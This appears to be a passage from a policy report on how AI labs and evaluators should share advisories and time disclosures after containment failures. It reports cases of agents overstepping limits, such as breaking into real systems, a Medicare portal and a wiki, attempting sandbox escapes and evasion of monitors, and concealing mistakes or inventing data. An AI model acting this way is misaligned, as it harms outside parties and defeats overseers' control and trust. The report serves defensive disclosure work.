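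Outside testing could help determine whether retraining has worked, but the developer decides who gets access before release. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported in September that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, which had not happened before. The institute's riskiest cyber evaluations were on hold at the time, though that may not have been why Anthropic didn't submit the model.

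### How the institute changed its practice

UK AISI could not retrain Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it changed how it ran its evaluations. After the incident it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and a review of its test design, including checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

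On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had made all three changes, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluations. Its cyber tests no longer include open internet access by default, and staff must justify using it. The institute took an hour to stop the runs and about nine weeks to restart most of its testing. It described the work so far as a first phase.

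Three weeks later, in its post on the alignment investigation, UK AISI (2026) wrote that evaluation environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as ...". This is a sensible rule for evaluators, who test models before anyone knows how they will behave. It also means that evaluators who receive a warning about one model's behaviour should check their environments even if they never plan to test that model.

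The institute's changes protect only its own tests, whereas JFrog's patch was available to every Artifactory customer. For similar protection, other evaluators have to write their own network rules and build their own monitors, which the institute is not trying to make compulsory. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to develop shared practices with companies but says the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements.

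Labs have more direct influence because they can set conditions before giving evaluators their models. OpenAI said on 4 August that it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access, monitoring and stop conditions. It also planned to bring together other labs, independent evaluators and national AI institutes within weeks to work on common practices.

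## What a shared advisory on a containment failure would say

Irregular told its other clients about the open internet connection within days, but neither Irregular nor those clients have published the message. Irregular had no standard form to follow. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) notes that companies tend to investigate such incidents internally, and that no widely adopted framework exists for confidentially sharing what they learn. Software advisories are a sensible starting point for a shared advisory because security teams already know how to use them.

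### Which fields carry over

If the advisory for ParcelBox lists versions 4.0 to 4.6 as affected, the law firm can check its version and know within a minute whether it has the flaw. A fault in an evaluation harness rarely has a version number, because an administrator can change a network setting without releasing a new version. The closest substitute is to describe the test machines and state who ran them and between which dates.

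An advisory about a model's behaviour would need to give the conditions in which it occurred as well as the model's name and version. Mythos 5 overstepped at UK AISI with an open internet connection and its cyber filters off, and a customer using a model with the filters on is in a different position. Listing only Mythos 5 as the affected product would also be too narrow, since models from other developers behaved similarly in the institute's simulations.

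Severity scores are poorly suited to containment failures. The scores for Artifactory's flaws looked too low for a sandbox, and a score for an open network connection would be even less informative. The connection is nearly harmless if the model on the machine is answering multiple-choice questions, but serious if the model is an agent instructed to attack something. An advisory on a harness fault could instead state what kind of agent was running and the worst outcome so far.

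The most useful figure for a behaviour is its rate, given with the number of runs behind it. Anthropic's count for Mythos 5, nine runs out of 43, would fit a true rate anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent if the runs were independent. Some agents followed messages that earlier ones had left, so the uncertainty is probably larger. A count of zero is uncertain too. The five models that never overstepped averaged about nine runs each, and a model that oversteps in one run out of five would still show no overstepping in nine runs about 13 per cent of the time.

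The law firm only has to check which version of ParcelBox it is running now, but a lab also has to check what its models did in past tests. Irregular said in August, in a statement quoted by Semafor, that there were no "current open issues". That was good news for future tests, but a client couldn't tell from it whether its own model had broken into something in April. The detection field therefore has to name the logs and transcripts to search, the dates to cover and the signs to look for.

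The remedy for a harness fault can be as clear as a software patch. The lab closes the connection and pauses the tests until someone confirms it is closed. When the problem is the agent's behaviour, an advisory can only list partial remedies, ideally with evidence for each, such as how often the agent overstepped before and after its instructions changed.

A containment failure also needs an identifier, even though CVE rules probably exclude a private harness. According to the news site ComplexDiscovery, an Irregular spokesperson said Meta's incident came from the same issue Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. With a shared identifier, readers could have seen the connection for themselves. Ideally, the fault would have one number and each incident it caused would have its own. That could end the argument between Irregular and its critics over whether several break-ins with a common cause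 are one event.

The Traffic Light Protocol needs no changes, but if a whole notice has one label, that label must be strict enough for the most sensitive detail, which restricts who can read the rest. A short notice with the sensitive details in a separately labelled annex would reach more readers.

An advisory on a containment failure will need more revisions than most. Anthropic at first described mainly an operational failure, but within about a month it had added two alignment issues. The sender should mark the account of the cause as provisional and have a way to reach everyone who received the first version.

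### FLARE-AI and other formats for AI flaws

Researchers were working on reporting formats for AI well before the summer of 2026. In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell and Ghosh (2024) complained that people reported harms from AI ad hoc, without anything like the structure of CVD. The organisers of an event at that year's DEF CON hacker conference tried a more formal process. Participants received a description of what a model was meant to do, had to support their reports with valid statistics, and could take disputes to an independent panel. Requiring statistics makes sense for reports about a model's behaviour, since a single bad output is little evidence of how often the model produces it.

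Ghosh is also a lead author of FLARE-AI, the most developed of these formats. Its design responds to five problems that Longpre and colleagues found in their comparison of 12 existing systems:

- Many AI researchers did not know the reporting channels existed.
- Each system accepted different kinds of problem, and reporters struggled to tell which.
- The forms ranged from seven fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53 on the form of MITRE, a US research organisation.
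- The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.
- Few systems gave guidance on material that is illegal to possess, such as images of child sexual abuse.

They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act on. Recipients particularly wanted to know whether the reporter had gone public or was about to, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms collected this.

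FLARE-AI's compromise is a form with six required fields and up to 30 in total. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which other fields appear. The core of a report is the reporter's identity, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the impact and the time. Reporters can add steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics, evidence files and their plans for publication. The form produces a machine-readable file that the software can convert into the formats that CERT/CC, CISA and the CVE Program use.

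By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report. Reporters can download the file and send it themselves, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. If a report names a model, the software adds the model's developer and suitable coordinators to the distribution list. One submission can therefore reach several developers, which none of the developers' own forms allowed.

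This routing would not have helped much with the fault at Irregular. If Anthropic had filed a report on 24 July naming Claude Opus 4.7, the software would have suggested sending it to Anthropic. Anthropic would have had to add Irregular's other clients by hand, and it may not have known who they were. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to address flaws that spread through the AI supply chain. Their examples are fine-tuned models, shared training data and dependence on another company's interface. Shared test contractors could be another example.

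The format also needs to be more precise for reporting behaviours. The paper's sample report gives a flaw's prevalence as "uncommon", which would be far too vague for a case like Mythos 5, though the form has room for statistics. FLARE-AI is new, and its creators have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) proposes solving the routing problem by letting recipients choose which reports they receive. It takes up an idea from an earlier paper by Longpre and others for disclosure centres that tag each incoming report and let organisations subscribe to the tags that concern them. For example, Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency to "Impacts: Cybersecurity".

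With subscriptions, the finder does not need to know who else has the flaw. For containment failures, tags naming contractors, evaluation software and benchmarks would be more useful than tags naming models. A lab could subscribe to "Irregular" without telling its rivals that it was a client, but it would have to trust the centre with a list of who tests its models.

### A notice for 24 July 2026

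The notice outlined here is invented. It uses facts that Anthropic published on 30 July and probably had by the evening of 24 July, when it had identified its first three incidents. In this scenario, Anthropic told Irregular that day, and Irregular wrote to all its clients.

| Field | Entry | Could it reveal an unreleased model or an affected party? |
|---|---|---|
| Title and identifier | Live internet access on test machines meant to be isolated; fault 1, version 1 | No |
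| Affected systems | Irregular's cyber evaluation machines; a list of the recipient's own runs is attached | **Model:** yes, if clients see each other's runs |
| Dates | First known case in April 2026; start unknown; treat the connection as still open | **Model:** possibly, if the date is exact |
| What happened | Agents broke into real systems in at least three cases; their instructions wrongly ruled out internet access | **Both:** yes, if the entry names the lab, model or target |
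| Severity | High: agents obtained working credentials and real data | **Party:** possibly, if the entry describes the data |
| Cause | Wrong network setting (provisional) | No |
| Model behaviour | At least one model continued after recognising that its target was real | **Model:** yes, if the entry names it |
| What to do now | Pause all runs on these machines; keep every log and transcript; do not probe any outside system found in them | No |
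| How to check | The checks listed below | **Party:** yes, if the entry gives outside addresses or company names |
| Reply | Tell Irregular by tomorrow: affected, not affected or still checking | **Both:** possibly, so replies go only to Irregular |
| Sharing label | Notice: TLP:AMBER+STRICT until the connection is closed, then TLP:GREEN. List of runs: TLP:AMBER+STRICT | No |

A client could start all of these checks the same day:

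1. With no agent running, test whether one of the machines can load an outside web page.
2. Ask Irregular for the machines' network logs and list every connection to a public address. An isolated machine should have none.
3. Search the transcripts for public addresses and web domains. The simulated machines had internal addresses, so public ones should stand out.
4. In the transcripts that remain, look for account registrations, uploads and credentials from outside the simulation. Look also for passages where the model considers whether its target is real, as the models in all three of Anthropic's incidents did.
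5. Compare the name of every invented company in the scenarios with registered web domains.
6. Write down which sets of transcripts nobody has searched yet.

The transcript search uses a method that Anthropic also used later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan for public IP addresses and web addresses to select transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The list's last item is there because Anthropic's original search missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident.

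Company names need the most care. One of Irregular's invented companies had the same name as a real one, so naming the scenario would have identified an affected party to every client. Scrambling the name would not protect it, because a recipient could scramble a list of all registered domains in the same way and look for a match. It is safer to ask clients to check every name, or to let Irregular compare the runs itself.

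Run dates could help a rival guess when a new model is coming, because Irregular often tests a model in the last few days before its release. One of the three models in Anthropic's incidents was an internal research model that the public knew nothing about. Competition law may also restrict sharing some of these details.

The notice should not include whole transcripts, because a client can search its own without seeing another lab's. Anthropic planned to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the run that uploaded a malicious package, but held back the others to protect the organisations involved.

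### Tens of thousands of episodes

The fault at Irregular clearly deserved a notice, but agents misbehave often, and most cases are less clear-cut. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by Axios on 26 September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included sandbox escapes, hijacked websites and attempts to get around monitors. The figure came from unnamed sources and covered both tests and real-world use, including failed attempts. Most of the episodes had caused no known harm outside the labs.

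The total is large because labs run so many tests. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of adversarial tests, where the model could not solve the tasks without escaping. The rate would presumably be lower in ordinary use, but at 1.5 per cent, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts.

Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts, by contrast, found only four incidents as serious as the ones it had disclosed. The two figures are compatible because the scan counted only serious incidents, while the larger total included almost anything an evaluator might object to. Nobody could act on tens of thousands of advisories, but a lab that reported only completed break-ins would leave out near misses that could have warned others in time.

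A coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, has proposed a draft threshold for reporting, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Under its Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), members would report any case in which an AI system accesses or exploits an outsider's system without authorisation or breaches confidential information. They would also report certain near misses and any agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would have to preserve evidence such as prompts, tool calls and credentials.

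This is a threshold for confidential reports to a central body, which can be fairly low because only that body has to read them. The organisers compare the scheme to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, also look to healthcare and transport in designing a reporting system for AI that can handle large numbers of reports. An advisory needs a stricter test because every recipient has to do some work. Three questions would probably be enough:

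- Did the agent touch a system, account or data belonging to an outsider? If so, the lab tells the affected party, whatever it decides about an advisory.
- Could another organisation have the same fault, for example through a shared contractor, program, benchmark or way of testing?
- Is there something that organisation could check or change now?

The lab sends an advisory if other labs could have the same fault and could do something about it. It includes all other episodes only in a regular count.

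Harm is deliberately not a condition for an advisory. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. If harm were required, the May incident would not have led to an advisory at the time. Under these questions, other labs could have heard in May that they should check their package proxies. The Kimi K3 case would also qualify, as a low-priority notice to anyone running the same benchmark with GitHub reachable. Opus 5.5's escape attempts would not qualify, because Anthropic had set up the tests to provoke them. Publishing the rate of those attempts is enough.

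Each fault should also have a single advisory, updated as more cases come to light. All the known intrusions from Irregular's machines would then have produced one advisory. Security researchers who tried FLARE-AI warned that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested that software should group them by meaning because their wording may differ slightly.

### Who decides what counts

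At present each lab answers such questions about itself. A software vendor that ignores Mara's report knows she can publish it, but often nobody outside the lab finds a containment failure. If Anthropic had decided that its incidents were too minor to mention, probably nobody would have contradicted it, since the organisations it first contacted hadn't noticed them.

Labs can set a convenient threshold for disclosure without meaning to hide anything. Google did not disclose three intrusions because it thought Gemini had behaved appropriately, and Irregular counted several labs' incidents as a single issue. Both companies had reasons, but their decisions made the public record look better than it should have.

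Simple rules leave less room for this. LawAI, a legal research organisation, has criticised state laws that could require incident reports only when many contested conditions are all met. The SAFE draft does better because unauthorised access is usually visible in a log and intent makes no difference. A lab would have to report an incident even if its model treated the target as simulated. It is harder to judge whether another organisation could have the same fault, so labs should assume it could when in doubt.

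Labs have an incentive to report less even when the rules are clear. Axios notes that SAFE has no formal protection for companies that volunteer damaging details. A lab that reports every near miss will also look more dangerous than one that reports none. Publishing the number of runs alongside the number of episodes would help readers tell a careless lab from one that tests a great deal.

The best check is for an outsider to look at what a lab has set aside. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to all the transcripts from its incidents, and preparing for that review uncovered the January case. A reviewer could also sample the episodes that led to no advisory. If 300 chosen at random contain no mistakes, the reviewer can be about 95 per cent confident that the lab misjudged no more than 1 per cent of all such episodes. That could still mean up to 200 mistakes in 20,000 episodes, so it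 would make sense to sample most heavily from those in which an agent contacted an outside system.

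## When to tell whom: embargoes, affected parties and publication

A lab that decides to report a containment failure has to choose when to tell each group of people. Software vendors often tell nearly everyone about a flaw on the same date. When Tarn Software publishes its ParcelBox advisory, its customers and the public read about the flaw on the same morning, because Tarn has no other way to reach thousands of users whose names it may not know.

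A single disclosure date is tolerable for ParcelBox because, as far as anyone knows, nobody has stolen from the law firm yet. After a containment failure, an agent's files may already contain a stranger's passwords, and other labs may be running the same test that afternoon. Three deadlines then start running at about the same time, one for notifying affected parties, one for privately notifying other labs, and one for publication.

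Affected parties, other labs and the public need different information. An affected party needs to know which of its machines the agent entered, when, and which credentials it took. Another lab needs to know what to check in its own tests, but needs no information about the affected party. The public needs an accurate account, which takes the longest to prepare. If a lab writes one document for all three groups, the affected party and other labs will have to wait until the public account is ready.

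### The case for each order

Labs should normally tell affected parties first, because they are the ones being harmed, there are usually few of them, and they have no reason to misuse a description of their own break-in. A lab can warn them before it fully understands the incident, just as a bank calls a customer about an odd payment before it has found the thief. The usual objection is that a lab that doesn't know enough yet could send a small company's staff looking for an intruder who was never there. That risk justifies careful wording, but not weeks of waiting.

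Sometimes a lab should warn other labs even earlier. For example, it may learn on Monday that a test machine had an open internet connection, but need until Friday to work out whom its agents attacked. Other labs can act on the news of the open connection without knowing who was attacked. The early warning should leave out anything about the targets, because an affected party could otherwise hear of the break-in from a rival lab or a reporter.

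Publishing first makes sense when the lab can't tell who is exposed, or when the people it needs to reach don't answer. OpenAI's rules for flaws in other companies' software permit public disclosure when notifying the vendor may be futile because nobody can reach it or it doesn't respond. Publication also reaches labs the sender would never have thought to notify, but attackers read it too.

OpenAI's October plan lets software maintainers decide who learns first about ordinary flaws that AI finds in their software, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. That is sensible, since the maintainers have to write the fix and often know who depends on the software. But after a containment failure, the nearest equivalent to a maintainer is often the lab that ran the test, which is also the organisation with the most to gain from delaying disclosure.

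### A model of delay with invented numbers

Suppose a lab discovers that its agents reached the internet through a flaw in a program that other labs also use. The vendor needs 14 days to write a fix. A lab that hears of the problem can protect itself within a day by disconnecting the program from its tests. All the figures here are invented, and only their relative sizes matter:

- On any given day, there is a 2 per cent chance that the same flaw leads to an intrusion from another lab's tests. Such an intrusion does 100 units of harm.
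- If the details become public before the fix exists, there is a 15 per cent chance that somebody misuses them. That does 300 units of harm, because the program has many other customers.

The expected cost is then

*C* = *d* × *p* × *H* + *q* × *M*

where *d* is the number of days other labs stay exposed, *p* the daily chance of an intrusion, *H* its harm, *q* the chance that somebody misuses the details before the vendor closes the flaw, and *M* the harm from that misuse. Each day of delay costs 0.02 × 100 = 2 units. Publishing at once costs 0.15 × 300 = 45 units.

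| Choice | Days other labs stay exposed | Cost of delay | Cost of misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 1 | 2 | 45 | 47 |
| Tell only the vendor, then publish with the fix | 15 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Warn other labs at once, publish with the fix | 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 4.25 |

The last row is based on a 5 per cent chance that the full details leak from one of the labs, after which misuse would be as likely as if the sender had published them (0.05 × 45 = 2.25). The table includes no risk of misuse after the fix is released, which is optimistic because users were slow to patch in every one of the earlier software cases.

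Private notice does so well because all the harm from delay comes from a few labs running dangerous tests, while harm from misuse could come from anyone who reads a public notice. Warning only those labs prevents most of the harm from delay and adds little risk of misuse. With these numbers, warning them would be worse than silence only if the chance of a leak exceeded 62 per cent.

The gap between silence and immediate publication is smaller. If the vendor needed 23 days instead of 14, silence would cause 48 units of harm and immediate publication would cause 47. A long embargo without a warning to peers is therefore hard to defend, even when publication is dangerous.

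### When private notice fails

The result depends on the sender knowing whom to warn. If half the daily risk comes from small evaluators the lab has never heard of, they stay exposed for the full 15 days, and the total rises from 4.25 to 18.25. This is a realistic worry, since few people outside the business would have listed Frontier Security among the firms running UK AISI's benchmark software.

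Recipients also have to be able to act on a warning. They can disconnect a program in a day but can't retrain a model that quickly, and a warning that agents tend to overstep may only lead them to tighten some instructions. If the warning halved the daily risk instead of ending it, the total would again be 18.25. That is still better than silence, but by less, and the case for early publication is stronger because there is no fix to wait for.

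In other cases there is little to keep secret. After Irregular closed the connection on its test machines, an attacker could do almost nothing with the knowledge that it had been open, so a public notice would have been about as safe as a private one and would have reached more people. A private stage was useful for the day or two before the connection closed. After that, secrecy mainly protected reputations and a few identifying details.

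The formula counts only intrusions, so it gives no reason to publish once the other labs are safe. Google's three intrusions had reached that point by August. But publication also lets customers, researchers and governments judge how a lab behaves, which the formula leaves out. A private warning should therefore carry a publication date, or at least a date on which the sender will decide on one.

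The formula omits affected parties because there is almost nothing to weigh in deciding when to tell them. Each day of delay leaves their credentials usable and brings their logs closer to deletion, and telling them gives an attacker no new way in. A lab should start notifying them immediately, whatever it decides about the other two.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual public safeguards. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it entered a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the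 agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

OpenAI discovered the breach in its own review of old runs, which it began after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August, 54 days after the breach. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the total as 84 days rather than 83 because it counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

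Most of the public criticism concerned the full three months, but the two parts of that delay have different causes. The first 54 days were due to a failure of detection, so no disclosure policy would have shortened them. OpenAI then chose to wait another 29 days. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. During those four weeks, OpenAI knew of a way into a government server that the server's owner did not know about, and a human attacker could have found the same way in.

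There were also delays after the notice arrived. OpenAI sent it to a public address for reporting security flaws and described its subject as a "security vulnerability". Staff checked that inbox once a day and didn't open the message for 35 hours. They then spent several days confirming that the flaw was real, as a good vulnerability team would. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber defence agency, on 15 September. It didn't ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing.

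Under CVD, this was the correct channel for reporting a flaw, but not for reporting an intrusion. A flaw report can wait a day in a queue, but a report that an AI company's agent has already been inside the server should go to the people who handle incidents and probably to a national response team as well. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, also identifies the general email address as part of what went wrong. A phone call to the Signals Directorate on 12 August would have done more good than a complete report in September.

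The Australian documents give a reason to delay publication. The prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator didn't hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email, and government staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. If the company had published on 18 September, six business days after its email, the prime minister's office would have learned of the breach from the news. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September.

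On the same day, Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which presented evidence that agents had tried to hack three public data providers, including the Institute of Health and Welfare. The researchers found the traces in the public records of a web security service and linked two of the three attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported failed attempts on the US Department of Education and Canada's national archive. Agents that act on the open internet leave evidence on machines the lab doesn't control, so the lab can't count on choosing the date of publication.

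Other labs would also have benefited from knowing about the June attempts. The agents were doing ordinary data retrieval, not cyber exercises, and turned to hacking when other methods failed. A lab that had read only the July disclosures might reasonably have checked only its cyber evaluations. OpenAI had a record of the Medicare case six weeks before it became public, and could have told its competitors in one sentence to check ordinary research tasks with web access too, without revealing anything about Australia.

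### Philadelphia, Epoch AI and other affected parties

In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic reported a group of such actions on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, after reviewing its own records. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The tip had been marked as spam, so it seems to have misled nobody.

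The delay was shorter than in the Medicare case, but the police had less chance of discovering the problem without help, because a false tip looks like any other tip and doesn't leave the unusual log entries that an intrusion does. The same is true of the 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted through the US State Department's website, according to a New York Times report that Willison quotes. In such cases only the lab knows that the sender was a machine, and notice is most useful in the first hours, before a detective or an official acts on the submission.

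Some parties have checked for themselves whether they were affected. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated its own sites in the autumn and found that OpenAI's agents had edited some of them. Unlike a large organisation, the owner of a small website usually can't run such an investigation and may not think to try.

Three further events occurred in October at Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI progress. Agents probed its website and impersonated members of its staff during an alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents accessed no private data. Epoch AI published this report itself by early December, within about nine weeks of the earliest possible date for the events. We still can't tell who noticed the agents first, since either organisation could have found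 them in its logs. But publishing its own report is much better for an affected party than reading about its case in someone else's announcement, and it can only do so if it has the facts early.

An affected party that publishes can disrupt a lab's timetable, and labs may see this as a reason to delay telling that party. The lab can ask the party to withhold details that would endanger others, such as an unpatched flaw in shared software. The lab has little standing to ask for more, because the party never agreed to take part in the test and has no obligation to the lab.

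### The wiki incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents filled DSEwiki, a German website for software developers, with their own messages. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts the number of posts at roughly 17,000. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September.

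Reuters, which had the research first, reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the episode for weeks. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the findings before publication. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* treats that complaint with some scepticism, since the company apparently already knew about the episode. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for such cases within weeks.

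OpenAI's reason for staying silent about the wiki incident was that it had classified it as *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, and so as a research finding of a kind it had published before. It had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident, following the usual procedure for those. The Next Web accepts in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the distinction is real, because only the Hugging Face case had security consequences for a third party.

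The distinction between a security lapse and a model's disposition is real, but it shouldn't decide who is told. The 17,000 unwanted posts are a nuisance to the wiki's owner in either case. Other labs would have wanted to know as well, because agents from supposedly separate runs had found a public place to leave each other messages. UK AISI's agents did something similar on GitHub in late July, about a month after the posts on the wiki stopped. A warning would have been directly relevant to the institute's test, though nobody can say whether it would have changed how the institute ran it.

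### OpenAI's disclosure process

OpenAI published the promised process on 16 September, together with six new cases. Under the rules that Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe, any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks:

- Cases that are ready for disclosure become public within six business days.
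- Cases that need a minor investigation become public within 12 business days.
- Cases that need a larger investigation take longer. This track will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties.

OpenAI can issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, and it can withhold details for security or legal reasons or to meet its responsible disclosure obligations. Employees who argue unsuccessfully for making a case public can take it to senior leadership. The company says it will favour transparency when it is unsure how much an incident matters, which is the right default for near misses.

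The time limits are an improvement, because others can now notice if OpenAI misses a date. But the limits can start only after somebody has found the case, and the earliest of the six cases published in September happened the previous October. Employees can also appeal no higher than the leadership that, according to Reuters, had kept quiet about the wiki.

Had the tracks applied to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, the limit of six business days would have ended on 20 August and the limit of 12 on 28 August, both well before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. However, the breach involved a third party, so it would probably have gone on the track for larger investigations, which has no fixed limit. Leaving it out of the six cases of 16 September is defensible as a decision about publication, because Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before. But the tracks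 have no separate, much shorter limit for telling the affected party, so a slow investigation can again delay the notice.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) shortly before the process came out that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that US transparency laws would not cover events like the wiki. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide framework had explicit disclosure standards.

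### What the process promises other labs

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* lists AI developers alongside researchers, policymakers and the general public as people OpenAI wants its findings to inform. Every track that Fried and Sabin describe ends in publication, and none includes privately telling other labs first. The framework mentions competitors only as partners with whom OpenAI would like to develop more objective criteria.

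This is good enough for many cases. One of the six reports describes models that tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data during training. Another lab would lose little by reading that report in the second week, because no outsider is in danger and the problem takes months to fix.

The timetable is not good enough for a fault that other labs may share. Six business days are at least eight calendar days, or 16 units of delay in the invented example, and 12 business days are at least 16 calendar days. Irregular, by contrast, took two days to tell OpenAI about its open connection. The greater weakness is that the track for cases involving third parties has no time limit. A fault in a vendor's software or a contractor's test environment involves a third party almost by definition, and these are the cases most likely to recur at another lab.

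OpenAI could fix this without changing its publication dates. It can already issue an initial notice, and it could commit to sending one privately to any lab that might share a fault, within a day of suspecting that the fault is shared. The notice would need to list only what to check and what to switch off. OpenAI would lose little if the fault turned out to be only its own, since a competitor would have spent an hour checking a network setting unnecessarily.

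### The cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that they can coordinate the timing of a disclosure. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

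A long embargo suits this case mostly because it was not a containment failure. No agent had left its test, and the weaknesses have always been in the mathematics.

Defenders can act without knowing the secret by moving to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. These methods rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses, so a bank can start switching today without learning which of its present algorithms is weak or why. Administrators could likewise install the 2008 DNS patch without knowing the details of the flaw it fixed. After a containment failure, a lab can take a first step without details, such as disconnecting a program, but it can't search its old runs without knowing which machines and dates to check.

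The remedy is also slow. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, and most organisations will presumably take longer. Publishing the methods now would give attackers a long time to exploit systems that haven't migrated. In the model's terms, the chance of misuse before the fault is fixed is high, and the harm would be enormous. An open network connection, by contrast, takes minutes to close, so an embargo of months would protect nobody.

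According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, so there is also no known victim who urgently needs to learn which of their files a stranger has read. Only a few researchers know the details, and their companies have restricted access to them. By contrast, the evidence of an agent's break-in is in the logs of Hugging Face, GitHub or an Australian ministry, and any of them can find it and publish.

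Anthropic seems to decide whether to publish a result based on what an attacker could do with it. In July it published two other cryptographic results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk.

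The embargo may not last, even for mathematics. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, and they point out that American labs are not the only ones doing research. A second discovery ended the Heartbleed embargo within a week. Announcing that weaknesses exist may speed up the search for them, but without the announcement few organisations would hurry to migrate. The labs are betting that defenders will migrate before someone else finds the weaknesses.

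The public announcements were also inconsistent. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, it issued a notice with two other federal bodies that found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. People who receive a warning without details can judge the threat only by the warning's tone, so those who send one need to agree on the wording beforehand.

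Telling the government first made sense here because no vendor owns the mathematics, and someone had to alert everyone who relies on it. With a fault in a shared sandbox, the other labs and the contractor are the ones who can act, and a government told first would still have to pass the message on to them. The statement mentions no other government, which leaves the US government to decide which of its allies hear more. It also doesn't say whether either company told the other before both had gone to the authorities.

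## Organisations that pass incident information between labs

A lab that wants to warn its competitors privately has to know whom to contact, and it may want to stay anonymous. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies have the same problem when hackers attack them. Many of these organisations belong to an *information sharing and analysis centre* (ISAC), a membership body through which firms in one sector exchange security information. The AI labs' nearest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its six members include all four labs whose models broke into outside systems from Irregular's test machines.

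### How an ISAC works

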